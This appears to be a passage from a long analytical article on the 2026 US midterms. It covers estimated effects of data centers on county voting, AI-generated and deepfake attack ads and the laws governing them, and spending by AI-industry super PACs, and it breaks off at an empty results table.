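Adjusting for past voting, population, race and ethnicity, how rural a county is, and recent voting trends removes almost two-thirds of the gap in deep-red counties with large data centers. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to come from the kind of county that gets a data center. Differences that Humans First didn't measure could account for some of the remaining 0.75 points, or could hide a larger effect.

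The gap was about a third of a point bigger where data centers were still proposals. That would make sense if people get angriest while they can still stop a project, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Humans First visited the nine bus-tour counties in September during a campaign it called the "Data Center Revolt", and it presumably chose places where people were already upset. It checked whether these counties had diverged from similar ones between 2020 and 2024, and found no comparable gap. That makes a long-running drift a less likely explanation, but results from nine hand-picked counties still can't be generalized to the others.

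Republican vote totals fell by an extra 1.1% in deep-red counties with large data centers, while Democratic totals showed no significant change. This suggests that some Republicans stayed home and few switched parties, but Humans First acknowledged that county totals can't settle this, because equal numbers of people may have joined and left the Democratic side. In a county that normally votes 65 to 35 for Republicans, losing 1.1% of the Republican votes narrows the margin by about half a point, which is much closer to the adjusted estimate than to the raw one. Humans First described its findings as an association, not as proof that data centers changed votes.

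Even the largest of these estimates is small compared with the national swing. An extra 2.2 points statewide could have decided only the Mississippi Senate race, and 0.75 points would have fallen just short even there.

A survey found a larger gap much closer to the sites. In October, *The Economist* matched its polling data to data center locations. People living within 2 km of a site were about six points more likely to support Democrats than people farther away, according to Talking Points Memo's *Data Centers*. Six months earlier there had been no difference. This change is better evidence than a single poll, since long-standing differences between neighborhoods are unlikely to appear suddenly mid-campaign. But the survey measured voting intentions rather than votes, and few people live that close to a site. If one voter in 20 did, the national margin would move by at most 0.6 points,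 even if every extra Democratic supporter had previously backed the Republicans.

Jael Holzman concluded in *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (Heatmap News, 2026) that concerns about data centers probably hadn't flipped many votes. The county figures fit that view for local effects. They can't show whether there was a nationwide effect, because comparing counties with and without data centers cancels out any shift that was equal in both.

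### A before-and-after comparison

To estimate the local effect properly, a researcher would compare the change in the vote near data centers with the change in similar places without them. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

**Effect = (near 2026 − near 2024) − (far 2026 − far 2024)**

Each term is the Democratic vote share, either near data centers or in the comparison places. Subtracting the 2024 result removes lasting differences between the two groups. Subtracting the change in the comparison places removes the effect of anything that shifted both groups equally, such as the Iran war or Trump's unpopularity. The shares in this example are invented.

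| Places | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 | Change, 2020 to 2024 | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near data centers | 37% | 38% | 49% | +1 | +11 |
| Similar places without them | 41.5% | 41% | 50% | −0.5 | +9 |
| Difference | | | | 1.5 | 2 |

In the 2026 results alone, Democrats did slightly worse near data centers than elsewhere, but the formula gives an effect of 2 points in their favor. The 2020 results show that places near data centers were already moving toward Democrats, by 1.5 points over four years relative to other places. Two more years at that pace would add 0.75 points regardless of data centers, reducing the estimated effect to 1.25 points.

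The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the data centers. The most obvious threat is suburban growth around many sites, and income is another. Wealthier and better-educated voters turn out more reliably in midterms, so a county with many of them can swing between a presidential year and a midterm just because different people voted. Matching places on suburban growth and income would help, as would checking whether the groups' trends differed over several earlier elections.

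*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) applies this kind of check to elections held after disasters. It finds no clear sign that incumbents and other candidates were trending differently before a disaster struck (p = 0.49). This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a small study can miss a real difference. The paper estimates that disasters raised incumbents' vote share by 1.9 points, but that estimate is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An effect of about one point from data centers would be similarly hard to detect without data from many places.

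There are probably enough counties for this comparison. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) lists 2,191 projects and places nearly all of them in 703 counties. It includes announcement dates and cancellations, so a researcher could identify counties where residents first heard of a project after the 2024 election. Counties where the developer dropped the plan before anyone heard about it would make a good comparison group, because a company had found them attractive too.

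Miklian also found that once a county restricts data centers, its neighbors become more likely to do the same. A county next to a disputed project is therefore a poor stand-in for a county without one, and a study that used it that way would tend to underestimate the effect on votes. He also found that residents of places with little local news often learned of projects late. If data centers moved votes, the swing should be smaller where people hadn't heard about the projects by November.

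Comparing precincts would be better than comparing counties, because a large county can contain both a village beside a construction site and a city 30 miles away. The study should use races for governor or senator, since several states redrew their House districts between the two elections. It would also need to account for advertising. According to Heatmap News, the Tech Oversight Project, run by former Democratic staffers, counted ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races, including 74% of the House seats that Democrats most wanted to flip. Democrats chose those seats because they thought they could win them, so Democratic gains there don't prove that the ads worked.

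No precinct study of this kind seems to have appeared by early December, nor any analysis relating the swing to increases in electricity bills. The effect of bills needs a separate test because a data center can raise them far beyond its own county. Watten and colleagues also checked whether data centers affected prices in neighboring states, since power lines cross state borders. A study of bills would have to compare customers of different utilities, ideally on either side of a service boundary within the same county. It would show whether Republicans lost votes because of higher bills, but not whether data centers had caused the increases.

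## AI-generated attack ads in the campaign

Campaigns in 2026 also used AI to make ads. Most of these ads came from Republicans, and many showed an opponent in a scene that never happened.

The most disputed ads contain deepfakes, which are realistic footage or audio of a real person doing or saying something they never did. Other ads use AI to invent a scene without impersonating anyone. One of many examples in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) is an ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which the Tooth Fairy can no longer afford to pay children in Governor Kathy Hochul's New York. AI can also generate routine images, such as a handshake, that an editor would once have taken from a stock library. The published counts of AI-generated ads include all of these uses, so they aren't counts of deepfakes alone.

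### How many ads there were

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looks for AI ads by following news reports, searching for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and having its staff watch for AI visuals. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the totals for May and September. The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

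| Counted by | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with no AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 88% | 73% |

The project found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the final total at $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. That 90% is probably a share of spending rather than of ads, because for the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% to 90% after October 11, Republicans would have had to release about 200 more ads in three weeks while everyone else released none.

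*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) cites an AdImpact estimate that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $10 billion on ads. Even $187 million is less than 2% of that. Like the totals for data center ads, the $187 million counts the full cost of each ad.

The method misses many uses of AI. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes but not subtler uses. Labeled ads are also easier to find, so the true share without a label is probably above 73%. The partisan gap could be somewhat smaller than it looks if Democrats mostly used AI in ways that nobody notices, but that would not fully account for a ratio of nearly seven Republican ads to each Democratic one.

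Travis Ridout, another of the directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans were quicker to use AI because their voters view it more favorably. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said they used AI because the ads are cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials. Those advantages apply equally to Democrats, so they can't explain the difference between the parties.

### Deepfakes of Schumer, Ossoff and Talarico

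In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which runs the party's Senate campaigns, posted a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The fake Schumer grinned and repeated "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said those words to a Punchbowl News reporter while explaining the Democrats' strategy on health care, but no camera had recorded him. A small label identified the video as AI-generated.

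A month later Representative Mike Collins of Georgia, who was running for the Senate, put out a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff in which the words were made up too. Ossoff appeared to say that he had voted to keep the government closed and had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Collins's campaign defended the video as an example of new tactics.

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a nearly 90-second video in which an AI-generated version of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, read the real Talarico's old posts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). After a line about radicalized white men, the fake Talarico added "So true. So true", according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The video carried an AI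 label. In June, the group Citizens for Sanity posted more AI videos of him on X, and his spokesperson told PolitiFact that his opponents were distorting his likeness because they could not rely on facts.

The best-known ad of the campaign came from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton. It shows Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders, then drawing himself with a crown, in crayon, over an open Bible. A notice about AI appears 20 seconds in. Dale Leal says the ad quotes things Talarico really said, while Rogelberg calls the speech fabricated. Both are partly right, because Talarico had said that God is nonbinary but had not rewritten scripture.

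Talarico replied with an ad filmed in a warehouse full of television sets playing the attacks on him. In it he says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough" (quoted in Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). Another Talarico ad, about data centers, carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI."

### Other ads by super PACs and candidates

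Outside groups made some of the harshest ads. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, ran a series of AI-generated ads that mocked Ossoff's reported campaign spending on hair and makeup by showing him getting beauty treatments. The ads had no AI label. Ossoff called them a slippery slope toward "the destruction of truth in political debate" and demanded that the group withdraw them.

In Michigan, an ad from the super PAC Front Line Action showed the Democratic Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, in an invented family photo with the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and four women in face veils. In another scene, El-Sayed played a board game whose cards included "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad was one of the most inflammatory, but it disclosed its use of AI both in writing and aloud, which almost no other ad did.

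An ad from Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, features an AI-generated version of her opponent, Josh Shapiro. The fake Shapiro says that AI made the ad, "thanks to big, beautiful data centers", and that he approved the centers quickly after their backers gave him money. Shapiro's spokesperson called the ad dishonest.

Republicans also used AI against each other. In January, Paxton shared an AI-generated video of Senator John Cornyn, then his rival in the Republican primary, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

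Democratic examples are rarer and mostly milder. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, while running for governor, released a largely AI-generated video of himself boxing Donald Trump, which would be hard to mistake for news footage (Caldwell, 2026, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*). Democrats paid for 12% of the ads in Wesleyan's October count, or about 26. Shuham found that they used AI more behind the scenes, for instance to draft fundraising emails and monitor what chatbots tell voters about candidates.

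### "His own words"

The makers of these videos usually defend them by saying the content is true. The NRSC said it had used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words" and had added a disclaimer. Campaigns have long quoted their opponents, often with a sinister voice-over and an unflattering photograph, and few people consider that dishonest.

But the video adds to what Talarico wrote. He wrote the posts years apart, and the fake Talarico reads them one after another with evident pleasure. The NRSC also seems to have added "So true." A viewer could reasonably believe that Talarico had recently filmed himself saying all this. The co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in Common Dreams' *This Should Be Illegal* (2026) that voters have "no realistic way" to know they are watching a fake.

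Front Line Action's defense is weaker than the NRSC's. It told CNN that its ad was based on El-Sayed's public statements and on records about him and "individuals associated with or supportive of his campaign." The ad showed the cards on El-Sayed's table, but other people's statements can't establish what he believes.

The other common defense is that the ads are satire. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes an ad in which an AI-generated Sherrod Brown turns up uninvited at a birthday party and eats the leftover cake. Rahmanan suggests that the makers of such ads may care as much about getting people to share them as about changing minds. An ad that everyone recognizes as a joke deceives nobody, but the satire defense doesn't cover a realistic AI-generated Schumer speaking to the camera.

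The AAPC Foundation, which is tied to a trade association of political consultants, surveyed 1,568 likely voters, and 95% called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. That description fits Collins's video of Ossoff, but the NRSC's video of Talarico mostly used his real words, so the 95% can't be applied to every deepfake in the campaign.

### Why the rules rarely applied

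No federal law deals specifically with AI in political ads. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined Public Citizen's request to write a rule, saying that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban covers a candidate who pretends to speak on behalf of an opponent. An attack ad that names its real sponsor arguably doesn't do that, even if the opponent's face and voice are fake. The commission also had too few members to take enforcement action when the Schumer video appeared.

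States have done more. According to Solender, four prohibit certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 others require some form of disclosure, though other counts differ by one or two. Georgia doesn't require a label, so the Senate Leadership Fund didn't break any state rule by leaving one off its Ossoff ads.

Texas has one of the oldest and strictest laws on election deepfakes, but it didn't protect Talarico. Since 2019, making and distributing a deepfake within 30 days of an election, with intent to deceive and to influence the result, has been a crime there punishable by up to a year in jail, according to KEYT. The NRSC released its video almost eight months before the election. The law also applies only to state races, Common Dreams reported, and a bill to remove the 30-day limit and require labels failed in the legislature.

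State deepfake laws may not apply to ads by candidates for Congress. Federal campaign finance law overrides state law on federal elections, and courts have not settled whether that includes deepfake laws. Federal law also forbids broadcasters to censor a candidate's own ads, so a TV station could not have refused Paxton's ad about Talarico. It could have refused Front Line Action's ad about El-Sayed, because Front Line Action is not a candidate.

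The First Amendment is the biggest obstacle to state laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who made a parody ad with an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two California laws passed in 2024. One banned materially deceptive AI content about candidates around elections, and the other required large platforms to block or label it. The first law exempted parody only if it carried a label in letters as large as any other text in the video, and a label that size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's ad. A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025, the first because it restricted too much protected speech and the second because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

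Kohls had less success challenging Minnesota's ban, which a federal appeals court refused to block. The court ruled on procedural grounds, so its decision doesn't show that such bans are constitutional. A state could probably defend a modest label requirement more easily than a ban.

Google and Meta require political advertisers to disclose realistic AI content, and TikTok doesn't accept political ads. But these rules mainly cover paid advertising, and a party committee can instead post a video on its own account, as the NRSC did on X.

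Democrats wanted to require campaign ads nationwide to disclose their use of AI if the party won Congress, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). They have since won, but Trump could veto such a bill, and his White House posts AI-generated attacks on his critics.

### What experiments have found

Deepfakes can deceive people, though not necessarily better than older methods. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger showed invented scandals about politicians to more than 5,000 Americans. Over 40% of those who saw a deepfake video believed it, but about as many believed the same story when it was presented as text or audio. They made the deepfakes several years before the 2026 campaign, with much weaker tools, so the result may understate how convincing current ones are.

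Warning labels don't seem to stop deepfakes from influencing people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, who watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Most, including people who said they believed the warning, relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt even after being warned that the video was fake. They were judging a stranger, though, and voters who already have an opinion of a senator may be harder to influence. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the way they framed the task encouraged people to use the video.

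Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a larger experiment on written messages, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. Telling people that AI had written the arguments did not significantly change this effect, although about 95% believed the labels they saw. This is less troubling than the result for fake confessions, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

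An AI label may still hurt an ad's sponsor. In a 2024 experiment with about 1,000 people, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University found that viewers thought less of a candidate whose ad carried an AI disclaimer. If that holds in real campaigns, it would help explain why most sponsors left labels off. Disclosure laws could then deter deepfakes without protecting the people depicted in them.

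Experts also worry that people will stop believing real footage, as Walker (2026) reported in September in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested a version of this concern in *The Liar's Dividend*, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation regained some support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen it on video. This is fairly reassuring, but people may doubt video more as they see more convincing fakes.

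### Whether any ad changed a result

There is no good evidence that an AI-generated ad decided a race in 2026. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) points out that Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won by 12 points. Ossoff, El-Sayed, Hochul, Shapiro and Brown also won.

That record doesn't prove the ads had no effect, since Republicans lost most competitive races whatever kind of ads they ran. Talarico might have won by 13 points without the deepfakes. His margin was five points larger than Gina Hinojosa's in the governor's race, which would be surprising if the ads had badly damaged him. But Paxton's troubles could easily have hidden some damage.

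The evidence for a backlash is also weak. According to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, three Republican-endorsed candidates for a school board near Columbus, Ohio, published AI clips of their three opponents saying outrageous things in the fall of 2025. The candidates who published the clips all lost, but they might have lost anyway, as Republicans did in many places that fall.

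Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments with about 34,000 people and found that seeing an ordinary political ad changed vote intentions by an average of roughly 0.7 percentage points. An AI ad would have to be much more effective than that to change the result in any but the closest races. Nearly all of the AI ads attacked Democrats, so if one changed a result, it was most likely in a race that a Republican narrowly won. Those races have received far less attention than the Democrats' upsets, and no study of AI ads in them seems to have appeared by early December.

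## Where the AI super PACs spent their money

Parties and candidates paid for most of the ads described so far. The AI industry's political money went mainly through two rival networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First. Their filings with the Federal Election Commission show who gave the money and which candidates it supported or opposed, but not why the networks chose those candidates.

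### Donors and party arms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million for AI-friendly candidates from both parties, according to Fortune (2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It gave each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs ads about legislation and doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

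The same donors can make opposite appeals through the network's two arms. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while the network's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". NBC News reported that Think Big spent more than $1 million each on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress running in Illinois, with ads on topics such as their votes for the Affordable Care Act. Most people who saw these ads had no reason to connect them with AI, so the results of those races are weak evidence of what voters thought of the industry.

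Public First has the same structure. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Public First Action, headed by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, does policy work. By April, the only disclosed gift to the nonprofit was $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic announced another $20 million in July. It stipulated that its money could not go toward elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side.

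The condition doesn't completely separate Anthropic from the campaign. If Anthropic's money covers the nonprofit's policy work, the nonprofit can spend its other donations on elections without having to name those donors.

The OpenAI-linked money in Leading the Future came from the Brockmans, not the company. Brockman called it a personal donation, and OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. So it would be wrong to call Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC. But Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, helped found the group, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

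The networks' announced totals are less reliable than their filings. In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but its filings showed a little over $75 million by then. More than $50 million of that came in 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2026), and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million in early 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, 2026). Some of the difference may have gone to the nonprofit, and some was probably money donors had only promised. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a figure of over $180 million, but that covers donors on both sides of the dispute and includes groups that don't disclose their donors.

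### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary on June 23 effectively chose its next representative. Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than three decades in Congress. Many candidates ran to succeed him, including Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, both members of the State Assembly, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy. Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed out of the race (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*).

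Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It requires large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, to publish their plans for preventing severe harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Leading the Future wanted Congress to override state laws like this one, and the network made Bores its first target.

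Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake punished candidates who wanted strict rules for crypto and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Such a campaign can work even if it costs far more than one House seat seems worth, because other legislators see what may happen to them. Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration agency ICE. The narrator of a Jobs and Democracy ad replied, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat."

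Published figures for the AI money in this race differ. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Sataua reported more than $8.1 million against him from Leading the Future and about $15 million for him from Public First, a total of roughly $23 million. The two accounts differ on the support for Bores, not on the attacks, which Hashim and Irwin put at $8.2 million. Subtracting $8.1 million from Sledge's total leaves $13.2 million in support, nearly $2 million less than Sataua's figure.

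The most likely reason is that Sledge counted only direct spending. A super PAC can also give money to another super PAC, which then reports the ads as its own. Public First did this in October, when it gave $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws who was running for Congress in San Francisco. The best figures for the networks' own ads in New York are therefore about $8 million against Bores and $13 million for him. Perhaps $2 million more reached the race indirectly.

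On either count, Bores had much more AI money behind him than against him. Coverage of the race often gave the opposite impression. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026), for example, focused on the effort to defeat him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year, and the AI networks supplied only a little over half of that money.

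Lasher won, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Bores, who had polled in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved, finished within a few thousand votes of him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation advocacy group Encode AI, attributed Bores' rise to a backlash against the attacks. The day before the primary, Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that the crypto industry's methods don't work for AI. That could be because few voters in 2024 had strong feelings about crypto, whereas a Manhattan Democrat in 2026 could gain from having AI billionaires as enemies.

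The backlash theory is plausible, but $13 million in supportive advertising could also lift an obscure candidate from single digits to second place. The attacks probably helped Bores mainly by bringing in that money and a lot of press attention. No one can tell these effects apart using the result of a single primary.

Leading the Future did not get an ally in Congress either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Calvin thought it telling that the network did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would continue to support candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." The campaign may still have worked as a warning, since Bores had written a state AI law and lost. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according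 to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### From the primaries to the general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and 42% of that went to the fight over Bores. By late October they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

Earlier counts show how much of the money came early. CNBC (2026) analyzed federal filings through June. A public radio report carried by WYSU (2026) used data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The totals in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) and in Sataua come from Tech Influence Watch, a project of the technology writer Molly White.

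| Reported by | Spending up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | End of June | The two largest AI groups, on 40 House and Senate candidates | At least $44 million |
| WYSU | Mid-July | AI super PACs, congressional races | $43.3 million |
| Jenkins | Mid-August | AI-focused PACs, federal races | $55.5 million |
| The Intercept | Late October | The two networks' direct spending on primaries and the general election | $59.2 million |
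| Sataua | Early November | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |

None of these totals includes state elections or Elon Musk's far larger donations.

The two figures from Tech Influence Watch, which are the easiest to compare, imply that AI groups spent about $23 million, or 30% of the total, between mid-August and the election. Spending fell less than it did at the two big networks, mainly because newer groups joined in and some money came at the very end. Tomorrow Together, a safety group, announced $4 million in spending in October. Another safety group, Guardrails Alliance, had by then spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

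Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending, or about $3 million of $59.2 million, had gone to competitive general election races by late October. That was about a third of their general election money. The other $5.5 million or so had gone to races where the winner was hardly in doubt.

Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million of the $8.5 million by October 26, and its network held $34 million in cash. The rest of the $8.5 million, about $1.1 million, would be Public First's. That closely matches what Sataua reports Public First spent on two Republicans, Scott Singer in Florida's 25th District ($857,426) and Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska ($274,485). In the Florida race, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on Singer's opponent, Representative Jared Moskowitz. So the dispute between the networks did not follow party lines, at least in that district.

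The 5% is too low for the campaign as a whole. The industry's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC that promotes data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham. That is more than the $3 million Sledge's figure implies for all competitive races. Some of the money may have gone to Graham's special primary, and some probably arrived in the last week. Sledge may also have left out Building the Future. Adding all $4.8 million and Tomorrow Together's $4 million would raise the share to about 15% of the $79 million, which is still small for groups that had talked of shaping the next Congress.

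Leading the Future's filings are harder to follow than most. The Intercept reported that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny. The totals by race should still be roughly right, because a super PAC must name the candidate each independent expenditure supports or opposes, whichever company it pays.

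### Why so little went to competitive races

The simplest explanation for the timing is that most House seats are safe for one party, so the primary is the only real contest. A group trying to influence who sits in Congress gets more for its money there, and turnout is lower. This explanation fits the networks' primary spending, most of which went to races that were in doubt, but not the several million dollars they then spent on general elections with predictable outcomes.

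Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." An unnamed Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley said that Leading the Future was "trying to hide right now", according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026). Opponents could attack candidates over the AI money meant to help them, as Annie Andrews did in South Carolina.

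A comparison with crypto supports this explanation. Defend American Jobs, a crypto super PAC, spent $72.5 million on 18 general election races that had been called by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). So the technology industry as a whole had not stopped spending on competitive races in 2026. Crypto companies don't build data centers on the same scale as AI companies or threaten as many people's jobs, so their support may have been less of a liability for candidates.

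Fear of a backlash is a weaker explanation for Public First, which asks for the kind of regulation most voters want. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million in all by mid-October, so Public First must have spent at least $22 million on the primaries. Its direct spending on the general election then fell to about $1 million. It may have found fewer races where its money could make a difference. Sledge noticed that general election candidates were trying to outdo each other on AI safety, and a safety group has little reason to choose between two candidates who both promise regulation. Public First also gave $3 million to Wiener's supporters, so it had not stopped spending altogether.

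Sledge thought the money in safe seats might be meant to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Leading the Future's choices in the fall fit that idea better than they fit its stated aims. It spent about $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran was an odd choice for a network that wanted only to reward believers in light regulation, but he was almost certain to be in the next Congress and might listen to a group that had helped him. Filings can't show whether he or anyone else will return the favor. Supporting likely winners also gives a super PAC a better record to advertise.

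The unspent $34 million suggests that Leading the Future was also saving for later. A super PAC can keep its money for the next election, and a large balance may influence lawmakers before the group spends any of it, especially while Congress is writing a preemption bill. In July, Axios took the network's $31.5 million balance as a sign that its biggest spending might still be ahead, but that spending had not come by late October. Hashim and Irwin expected Leading the Future to regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028.

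Leading the Future also had reason to save, because new donations had stopped. It had a little over $51 million in April and transferred $20 million to its two arms in the spring. That would leave about $31 million, almost exactly what it held at the end of June, so it can't have raised much more than it spent on other things in those months. It reported no new donations from July through September.

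Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, regretted giving to the group, according to a member of his staff. The Brockmans had been expected to give a second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. It had not arrived by June, when Brockman told OpenAI employees in a Slack message that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" about the distraction the super PAC had caused. In July, some of those employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. The Bores race can't be the only reason for the network's difficulties, because the second gift was already late before New Yorkers voted.

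Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in October that the industry's political spending clearly wasn't working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as an admission of failure. But Altman had not run either network, and he had good reason to distance OpenAI from one that was upsetting its staff. He also made the remark a month before the election, so it is better evidence of how people in the industry saw the spending than of what the spending achieved.

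Leading the Future has not publicly explained its caution. It declined to comment on the Brockmans' decision and did not reply to The Intercept's questions about its spending. Its rival Public First called the election result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That statement doesn't explain why Public First itself had spent so little on the general election.

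Public hostility probably explains most of Leading the Future's retreat, because it made candidates and donors wary. The network's search for allies in Congress explains its choice of safe seats better than hostility does. It still had $34 million a week before the election, so it could have afforded to compete in more races.

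## What the AI super PACs' money won and lost

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. At most about $28 million of that went to November's general election, because the two big networks alone spent $50.7 million on primaries. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that $50.2 million of the total helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The larger Democratic share doesn't mean the donors wanted a Democratic Congress, because an attack on one Democrat in a primary counts as help for another. About $21 million of the $50.2 million went to the fight over Alex Bores in New York.

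The total also combines money from groups that want opposite things. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, which puts the total at $72.3 million. Groups that want stronger rules for AI spent $44.4 million of that, or 61%, and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. Most of the "AI money" that some headlines said had lost the midterms therefore came from people who wanted more regulation.

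### Results in the close races

The table lists close general election races for which the spending is known. "Helped" includes money spent against the candidate's opponent.

| Race | Network or group | Candidate helped | Sum | Result |
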